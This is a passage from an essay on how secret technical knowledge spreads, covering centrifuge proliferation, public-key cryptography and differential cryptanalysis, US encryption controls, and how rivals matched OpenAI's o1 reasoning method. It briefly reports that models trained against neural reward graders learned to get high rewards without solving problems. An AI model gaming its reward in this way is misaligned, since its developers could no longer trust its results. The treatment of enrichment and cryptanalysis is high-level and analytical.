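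According to his chapter for Sokolski, 17 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control, and 14 developed these machines to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign assistance. (A summary of the article by the retired diplomat Peter Jenkins gives 13.) Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one to two years, and some teams were smaller. Australia's started with two engineers and had at most six researchers in its first three years.

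A prototype does not produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb, however. Union Carbide's estimates of five to eight years covered everything up to the production of highly enriched uranium. If both sets of figures are roughly right, a country would spend most of that time building enough machines and getting them to work together.

Kemp concluded that technology had stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments could no longer prevent a determined country from making suitable centrifuges. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that he thought many or most developing countries could assemble the resources the 14 had used. He wanted governments to pay more attention to why countries seek the bomb, whether for security or status.

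The 14 countries had no hired foreign engineers or smuggled parts, but almost all the programmes that started after 1958 had the published reports, so the figures do not show that these countries rediscovered the centrifuge. Before 1958, there seem to have been few substitutes for the secret information. The Manhattan Project had failed to make centrifuges reliable, and an independent West German group could offer Brazil only low-capacity machines in 1954. Kemp's cases are good evidence that competent engineers can turn a published description into a working machine, but weaker evidence that they could have done so without the description. This distinction made no difference to policy in 2014, because nobody could withdraw the reports.

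Kemp's count is also weak evidence about the chance of success, because it includes only countries that acquired centrifuges, which makes the 14 a share of successes rather than of attempts. Kemp rightly warns against drawing lessons only from the latest proliferation scares, but a list of successes is a selective sample too. The list also includes some of the world's most advanced industrial countries, such as West Germany and Japan.

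### Whether controls still cause delay

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, includes failed projects and gets quite different results. He counts 17 serious national projects to build a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they had taken about 17 years. If technology had been the main obstacle, later projects should have been quicker.

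Hymans blames bad management. In many of the countries that started later, political leaders interfered in technical decisions and promoted loyal people over competent ones. Libya made almost no progress with the equipment it got from Khan, and much of it was still in its crates when inspectors came to remove it. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Iran began its programme in the mid-1980s, and in January 2013 Israeli intelligence still did not expect an Iranian bomb before 2015 or 2016.

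These figures cover whole bomb projects, including some that used plutonium, so they do not directly contradict Kemp's claim about centrifuges. Kemp told MIT News that running a research programme is still hard, and that internal politics and bureaucracy seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. The figures also do not show that export controls worked. Hymans points out that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when later projects had already been struggling for two decades.

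Supporters of export controls rely more on how these countries got their equipment. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, says Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own, so they turned to foreign suppliers. *Preventing Illegal Exports* adds that the leaders of Iraq's centrifuge programme realised early that they needed foreign help and planned accordingly.

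But a government may buy abroad just to save time. Kemp says that Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya all had centrifuge programmes before the black market supplied them, and that what they got from Khan's network was often incomplete and unreliable. Iraq is a better example for supporters of controls, because Kemp accepts that foreign help brought forward the date at which Iraq and South Africa could have had a useful centrifuge capability. Experienced German engineers provided that help in both countries. Kistemaker's hope that know-how would be harder to spread than published theory was therefore reasonable, and tacit knowledge mattered for centrifuges as it did for weapon design.

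Kemp also accepts that controls cause some delay. According to Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kemp recognises that controls force a country to develop the technology itself and spend time solving the problems that arise, and that they can keep it from building high-performance machines. The remaining disagreement is mainly over how long the delay lasts and how much governments should rely on it.

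Both sides may be right about different countries. Many of the countries that built centrifuges without help were industrialised and stopped short of a bomb, while several that were determined to get one were poorly run and bought technology abroad. Export controls could slow a country like Libya, though they could do little to stop one like Sweden. This is a weaker claim than the one behind the agreement of 1960, and it depends on governments that want a bomb continuing to manage their engineers badly.

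### Inspection, intelligence and political pressure

The physical bottleneck failed first, in 1953, when the Soviet Union no longer needed a giant diffusion plant to enrich uranium. This did not help other countries until the design reached them. Identifiability failed next, between 1958 and 1960, because officials misjudged the reports they released. Those reports made the remaining secrets much easier to replace, because an engineer who had the reports could work them out. By the time the four governments agreed on secrecy, they could protect better centrifuges but no longer the basic one.

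Governments came to rely more on discovering weapons programmes and persuading countries to stop them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors can measure uranium and count machines however much a country's engineers know about centrifuges. But they depend on physical objects, and a small centrifuge plant has few for them to find.

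Inspectors can monitor the plants a government declares, but hidden plants have to be found first. Neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew about Iraq's large weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections, which gave the IAEA wider access in countries that accepted them. Even so, Iran's centrifuge programme remained largely secret until 2002, according to the National Security Archive.

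Political restraint has probably done more than inspection to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the countries in Kemp's study that could have made bomb material never built a bomb. He suggests that they valued good relations with countries such as the United States, and that many thought a responsible state should not build one. Jenkins, who was British ambassador to the IAEA, counts only nine countries that carried out, or probably carried out, secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. He says that all except Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. His tally must leave out North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

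Persuasion has not always been enough, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Hymans had warned in 2013 that an attack could help Iran build a bomb sooner by rallying the country's scientists behind the project.

Intelligence is also of little use if governments do not act on it. In his introduction to *Moving Beyond Pretense*, Sokolski complains that the United States delayed acting on what it knew about Khan and responded very late to evidence of enrichment in North Korea. It had also overlooked or excused Israel's nuclear weapons in the 1960s. In his view, officials often know enough about a weapons programme but find it inconvenient to confront the country responsible.

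## Cryptography, 1970–2000

Anyone who understands a new encryption method can run it on an ordinary computer, whereas even a small centrifuge plant has to be built. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, a note for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, Williamson (1976) estimated that a minicomputer could complete one pass of his new method in about five minutes. In the simple timing model, p was close to zero, so a rival's delay depended almost entirely on how long it took to get the knowledge.

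### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient creates two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. The best-known version, RSA, relies on computers being able to multiply two large prime numbers easily but having no known quick way to recover them from the product. With the small primes 5 and 7, for example, the public number is 35. A sender turns the message 2 into 18, the remainder when 2³⁵ is divided by 35, and a recipient who knows the primes can turn 18 back into 2.

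James Ellis had the idea of encryption without a shared secret key at GCHQ, while thinking about the trouble armed forces had in managing their keys. Like everyone else, he had assumed that sender and recipient needed one. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report about a telephone on which the recipient adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper cannot make out the speech. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work similarly, and proving within a few minutes that it was possible in principle.

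In January 1970, James Ellis reported inside GCHQ his proof that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but he didn't know enough number theory to produce a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one almost four years later. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes what was essentially RSA in about a page. Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme in January 1974, and later a simpler one that lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line.

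Civilian researchers then made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, proposed public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published the key exchange in November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described RSA in April 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its own work until December 1997.

| Idea | Secret discovery | Open discovery | Lag |
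|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The lag given for the key exchange is a minimum, because Williamson wrote the method down long after he thought of it. Counting from his similar scheme of January 1974 would make the lag nearly three years.

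Public-key cryptography is better evidence of rediscovery than the nuclear cases, since the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos and most centrifuge programmes had Zippe's reports. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts GCHQ's claim to parallel invention.

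The civilians also worked faster, getting from the general idea to RSA in ten months, while GCHQ took three years and ten months to make the same step. Any interested mathematician could read Diffie and Hellman's paper, but only people with access to GCHQ's reports could work on Ellis's problem. Williamson put off writing up the key exchange partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, and he admitted that he lacked the background to follow relevant work in the open literature.

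GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the STU-III secure telephone, dates from the 1980s, long after the academic papers. But Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history, so there may have been earlier ones that are still secret.

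### A secret that lasted longer

The intelligence agencies were better at keeping differential cryptanalysis secret. This is a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and a team at IBM knew about it by 1974, when it was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) is an account by one of the designers. The team built DES to resist the technique and published the whole cipher, but kept the reasons for its design secret because it had concluded, after discussions with the NSA, that publishing them would reveal the technique and weaken the American lead in cryptography.

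An attacker who tries to follow one message through DES soon gets lost, because the cipher mixes in bits of the unknown key in each of its 16 rounds. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. If the cipher combines messages m and m′ with the same key bits k, the key cancels out:

(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

Here ⊕ compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering the cipher's first lookup tables without knowing the key. Some differences come out of the tables more often than others, so the attacker can guess a likely path through the remaining rounds and, with enough pairs of messages, work out the key. IBM chose tables in which no input difference produces any one output difference more than a quarter of the time, which makes any such path very unlikely to hold over many rounds.

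Academics rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, again using it on FEAL. Soon afterwards Biham and Shamir showed in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that it could break versions of DES with up to 15 of the full cipher's 16 rounds faster than trying every key.

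The secret had lasted about 16 years, compared with an average of 4.2 years for the three public-key ideas (dating Williamson's from January 1974).

Demand probably explains much of the difference. Hellman could see in the mid-1970s that computers and communications were merging, and that businesses would need encryption that governments were not going to provide. Companies would face the same trouble with keys that armies had. Differential cryptanalysis is useful mainly to people who break or design ciphers, and few civilians did either at the time.

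The design of DES also helped to keep differential cryptanalysis secret. Civilian researchers could study the published cipher, and they worked out several of the rules behind its tables, but for years they did not find the attack that the rules guarded against. Most of them were trying to break DES, which was designed to resist that attack. The attack was easier to find once they had a weaker target in FEAL, which appeared only in the 1980s.

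Luck may have mattered too, but there are too few cases to tell. Ellis might never have had his idea if he had not read an old report about telephones.

IBM's silence led many outsiders to speculate that the NSA had put a hidden weakness into DES. Flerov had correctly inferred a bomb project from missing physics papers, but these critics were wrong to infer a weakness from the missing design rules, which hid a strength. They had better grounds to complain about the key's length. The NSA had asked IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so searching through all of them was 256 times easier than with 64 bits. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, later said that the aim was to protect people and companies from everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. Computing power was thus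 a physical bottleneck on codebreaking but hardly limited the use of codes.

### Letters, patents and grants

According to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified but had no clear legal power over people who had discovered it independently. No law made cryptographic research secret from the moment it was created, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear data.

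In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that publishing articles on encryption could break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

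Hellman tried to avoid a confrontation by asking the NSA which topics to leave alone. Its staff would not say, and they could hardly have done so without revealing which topics mattered. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented his students' papers for them, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, and the students stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action.

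The government also tried patent law, which lets it forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. In 1978 it issued two secrecy orders, one against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device, and one against three engineers in Seattle who wanted to sell a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed his work. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders that year.

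The NSA had a better chance to intervene before the research began. It reviewed applications for cryptography grants to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder, and approved one from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the NSA's history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The reviewers probably knew the subject better than any others in the country. They missed the threat because a research proposal describes what the applicant hopes to find, and even the applicant may not yet know what is dangerous about it.

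Inman then sought a law on cryptography modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress wanted to free American trade from military restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that threatened academic freedom, so the bill made no progress.

### Voluntary review before publication

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because its members did not have security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed instead that authors send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or delays, and authors could refuse. Davida, the only member to dissent, objected that reviewers could not easily separate basic research from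 knowledge that applied directly to real systems.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The burden was modest, but this record does not show that reviewers could recognise every dangerous paper. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" might slip through. Its review could also come late. MIT routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to other experts for comment at the same time, so copies would already have been circulating by the time the agency objected.

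Wallerstein thought other fields would find the review system hard to copy. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was also an expert reviewer with an obvious use for the results.

Even in this small field, one uncooperative reader could defeat voluntary review. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to withhold a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption. Xerox agreed, but one of the paper's reviewers leaked it on the internet and the NSA dropped its request, according to *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021). Inman recalled that voluntary review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

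Voluntary review also depends on the judgement of authors who want to publish. Hellman later regretted listening to his ego during the dispute instead of trying to work out what was right. Ord saw a similar conflict of interest in Fermi and Joliot.

### Software as a munition

Export rules restrained cryptography for longer than any attempt to stop publication did. American law put encryption in the same category as tanks and missiles, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the government rarely granted one for strong products. Many companies therefore sold foreigners a weaker version, which in the 1990s often had a 40-bit key. There are 65,536 times fewer possible 40-bit keys than 56-bit keys, the size DES used.

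The ideas had been public since the 1970s, but most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and much of that software came from a few large American companies. The government could pressure these companies even though it could not recall the published papers. Fischer and colleagues report that the NSA used export licences to get manufacturers to weaken products during design. By their summary, the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) opposed strict controls partly because many companies made only the export version, which left Americans with weak encryption too.

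The export rules worked badly against people who were not selling anything. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether he had broken the export laws, but dropped it in 1996.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the text programmers write to instruct computers. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In 1996 a federal district judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, the same objection critics had made to the *Progressive* injunction. When the government moved encryption to a different set of rules, she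 struck those down too.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. Fischer and colleagues call Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion a landmark defence of cryptography, but it has no force as a precedent because the court withdrew it in September 1999 and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003. The case never reached the Supreme Court, contrary to what Fischer and colleagues write. Other courts may still find the district judge's rulings persuasive, but they do not have to follow them.

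Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the internet for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence but would need one for the same chapter in electronic form. A determined foreign reader could type the printed code into a computer, so the distinction did little more than delay access.

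Junger lost in the district court in 1998, where the judge thought source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the court also said that judges should consider what code can do, and that the government may restrict code to serve a substantial interest, such as national security, if the restriction limits speech no more than necessary. Because the export rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they met this test.

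These cases make it harder for the government to stop an American from publishing code, but it might still win. No ruling that export controls on encryption were unconstitutional has survived appeal.

### Commercial demand and the end of most controls

Commercial pressure gave the government more immediate reasons to change its policy than the courts did. In the 1990s, businesses wanted encryption for the internet, and foreign companies were willing to sell it. Studies estimated that American firms were losing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Steve Walker, a former NSA official, told a congressional hearing in 1993 that encryption products were already widespread abroad and that the controls were only crippling an American industry.

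The Clinton administration first proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let investigators with a court order decode messages. Companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the government gave up on it in 1996. That year it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but companies still needed licences to export many strong products. In 1998 the government let companies send encryption to their foreign subsidiaries and raised the permitted key lengths. In January 2000 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions on retail products and publicly available source code, and the industry's campaign ended.

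By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser export rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted the new methods, as the agency had feared, but much more slowly than he expected, because at first there was a supply of encryption "but no demand for it". He also changed his mind about the benefits of strong encryption after thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design. He said that if he had the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to companies.

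Demand therefore worked against secrecy by giving civilians a reason to look for the same ideas and, later, by creating an industry that could lobby against the controls. While demand was low, voluntary review survived and few people used the published methods, which may have made the early controls look more effective than they were.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A few dozen civilian researchers were enough to end GCHQ's monopoly within about six years. AI has a much larger research community and companies that expect to profit from its results, so outsiders should rediscover a useful idea faster, other things being equal. But differential cryptanalysis suggests that a secret can last much longer if few outsiders have a reason to look for it, even when they can study a product that depends on it.

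In 2021, Fischer and colleagues considered whether the American government might use the same methods on AI. They thought few AI researchers would submit papers for voluntary review unless the risks became much more immediate and severe, and that the number of researchers would make such review hard to organise outside narrow subfields. They expected patent secrecy to be even less effective, because AI researchers usually put new results online almost at once.

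Cryptography and AI may differ more in the harm that publication causes. Strong encryption makes wiretapping harder, but it also protects the people who use it, including governments. Publishing a dangerous AI capability may not help defenders nearly as much, so the mild consequences of losing control over cryptography are weak evidence that losing control over AI research would be safe.

Cocks's encryption method needed only a computer and a page of instructions, while AI also depends on scarce chips. A mathematician could check the reasoning on that page by hand, but an AI company often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether a training method works. A rival that cannot see the results may have to repeat the experiment.

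## OpenAI's reasoning method and its rivals, 2024–2026

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI did not reveal how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores and published its method. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1, compared with the more than six years civilian cryptographers had needed to match James Ellis's secret idea.

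OpenAI had already published a good deal about how GPT-2 worked when it withheld the larger versions in 2019. With o1, it sold access to the model but kept the training method secret, so o1 is a more direct test of whether rivals can find substitutes for secret AI research.

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported large gains for o1 in maths, programming and science. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for the best maths students in American high schools, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, o1 did better than the experts with doctorates OpenAI had recruited for comparison.

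OpenAI attributed the gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and rewards make successful behaviour more likely. Two charts showed that o1 became steadily more accurate as OpenAI used more compute for this training, and also as the model had more time to reason about each question. The company published the model's reasoning on several sample problems, but not the algorithm, the training problems or how it calculated rewards.

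It also hid the raw reasoning from customers, who saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unedited, and it did not want to show unedited reasoning to users. It also cited "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. He disliked the decision because developers could no longer see how the model had reached its answers.

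OpenAI's announcement helped its rivals even though it left out the method. It showed that reasoning models worked, much as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb did. OpenAI also said that the main ingredient was reinforcement learning and showed that more compute would improve the results. A research director at another company could then move staff and chips to reinforcement learning with much less fear of wasting them.

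### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained the training. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had trained to predict text, and first made an experimental version called R1-Zero.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero problems in maths, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, and the model made 16 attempts at each. Simple rules rewarded correct final answers and presenting the reasoning and answer in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself, and at this stage DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions for the model to imitate.

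The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose all 16 attempts use the right format, but only 4 are correct. Those 4 receive 1 and the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the problems should be neither too easy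 nor too hard for the model.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches without having been shown how.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next it had the model write many answers, kept the best ones, added material on other subjects and trained on the resulting set of about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning covered everyday requests as well, with other models scoring the answers for helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement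 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, also outlines these stages.

### How close the scores were

R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME with one attempt at each problem, slightly higher than the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1. The 77.9% comes from a revision of DeepSeek's paper; the first version, in January 2025, gave 71.0% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1. These differences are small, since 3.5 percentage points is about half a problem on a 15-problem exam. When the models attempted each problem repeatedly and their most common answer was scored, o1 got 83.3% with 64 attempts and R1-Zero got 86.7% with 16.

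R1 was further behind o1 in science. DeepSeek reported 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against the 77.3% OpenAI had published for o1. Each company tested its own model, and a few tests cannot show that two models are equally useful. But R1, unlike GPT-4o, was clearly in the same class as o1.

On 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI announced a stronger reasoning model, o3. DeepSeek had therefore caught up only with what OpenAI could do in September.

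### How far this was rediscovery

DeepSeek was not the only company to follow o1 quickly.

| Model | Company | Released | Time after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
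| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |

The early models were weaker than o1, but DeepSeek reported that R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on the AIME, above the 44.6% of o1-preview, the version OpenAI's customers could use at the time. Four companies produced similar models within five months, so the secret evidently had substitutes, at least for companies with skilled staff and enough chips.

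DeepSeek was working in this direction before OpenAI released o1, and had published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. After R1's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is good evidence because OpenAI had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. It resembles the National Security Agency's acknowledgement that Diffie and Hellman had worked independently.

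But unlike Diffie and Hellman, DeepSeek's researchers knew that someone had succeeded before them and that reinforcement learning was the way to do it. They were in much the same position as the three physicists at Livermore, who knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long rivals would have needed without the announcement. News reports in November 2023 described a secret OpenAI project, Q*, that was making progress on school mathematics. If OpenAI already had the essential result then, its lead lasted at least 14 months, until R1, and only the last four of those months came after the announcement. But the reports were themselves a hint, and DeepSeek published GRPO three months later.

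OpenAI's silence probably led its rivals to run some unnecessary experiments. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on something more elaborate, such as a second model that graded each step of the reasoning or a search through many possible continuations. OpenAI had published work on grading individual steps in 2023. DeepSeek tried both ideas and said in the first version of its paper that it could not get them to work well on a large scale. It also avoided using neural networks to grade answers to reasoning problems, because in long training runs models learned to get high rewards without solving the problems. Publishing these findings spared other developers the same experiments.

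OpenAI has never released o1's full method, so R1's may differ from it. A different method is still a substitute if it gives the same result.

### What a lag between models measures

Researchers often estimate how far ahead the leading companies are by comparing release dates. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different methods, it had reported a gap of about a year. Open models may have narrowed the gap, but part of the difference between the two estimates comes from the change in method.

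Gaps between the leading companies can be even shorter. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete it. A rival's model did the same about a month later.

A month is too short to see a competitor's result, work out how to match it and train a new model, so the second company must have done most of its work before the first result was known. The gap suggests that the two were developing similar abilities at the same time. We cannot infer from it how long either would have needed to reconstruct a method that only the other had.

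Comparing release dates also leaves out the time before an announcement. Suppose a company discovers a method and uses it privately for ten months before releasing a model, which a rival matches four months later. The measured lag is four months, but the company had the method to itself for fourteen. If it never releases a model that uses the method, there is no lag to measure. Differential cryptanalysis would not have appeared in such a comparison during the 16 years when only IBM and the intelligence agencies knew of it.

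A lag also doesn't show how the follower caught up. It may have found the same method or a different one, trained on the leader's outputs, hired the leader's staff or bought more chips. Even a long lag doesn't show that the leader kept its method secret, because a company that knows exactly what to do may still have to wait for hardware. These measurements are a good guide to how soon an ability will spread, but not to how well companies keep secrets.

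### Learning from a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. DeepSeek compared distillation with its own method, reinforcement learning, on an open model of 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The model scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's outputs. A developer with access to a stronger model could therefore get a better result by distilling it than by repeating the original research on a small model.

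In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a suspicion that DeepSeek had built R1 with "weights distilled from o1", but distillation copies a model's behaviour without providing its original weights. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some web pages used to train its base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of that training.

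OpenAI's accusation and Chen's praise can both be true. Text from OpenAI's models may have improved DeepSeek's base model, and DeepSeek may have discovered for itself how to train that model to reason. Customers could not see o1's raw reasoning, so a rival could have copied only its answers and summaries. Unless DeepSeek misdescribed R1-Zero's training, distillation during reinforcement learning cannot explain the model's improvement from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such a misdescription is unlikely, because other researchers have since obtained large gains with the published method.

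American companies made broader accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many people replied that American AI companies had themselves trained on other people's writing without permission, which is a fair complaint about hypocrisy but not evidence against the accusations.

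Anthropic's figures are hard to interpret, and outsiders cannot check them. DeepSeek's share is less than 1% of the total and tiny compared with the 5.3 million attempts that R1-Zero made in training. But it is nearly a fifth of the 800,000 samples in R1's third stage, and good answers from a stronger model can be far more useful for training than a model's own failed attempts. The accusations concern Claude rather than o1, so they are not evidence about how DeepSeek made R1.

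Distillation lets a rival copy some of the results of a secret method without learning the method. Hiding the raw reasoning makes this harder, but the company still has to show its customers the answers. The rival must wait until the product is on sale, however, and depends on someone else to make the next advance.

### Staff who change employers

AI researchers often move between competing companies, as *Restricting Dangerous Research* says. California, where many of the leading companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on o1 and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

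A researcher who leaves is not allowed to take documents, but she still remembers which experiments failed. She also brings the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found important among weapons designers. Trade-secret law forbids her to reveal specific secrets, but her former employer will find it hard to prove that she did so in a conversation with new colleagues.

DeepSeek, however, probably did not build R1 by hiring staff from OpenAI. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University examined the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Some of the others had spent time in the United States, though not necessarily at OpenAI. Meta could hire people who knew OpenAI's methods, but DeepSeek seems to have relied mostly on its own researchers and on what others had published.

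### Two criminal cases

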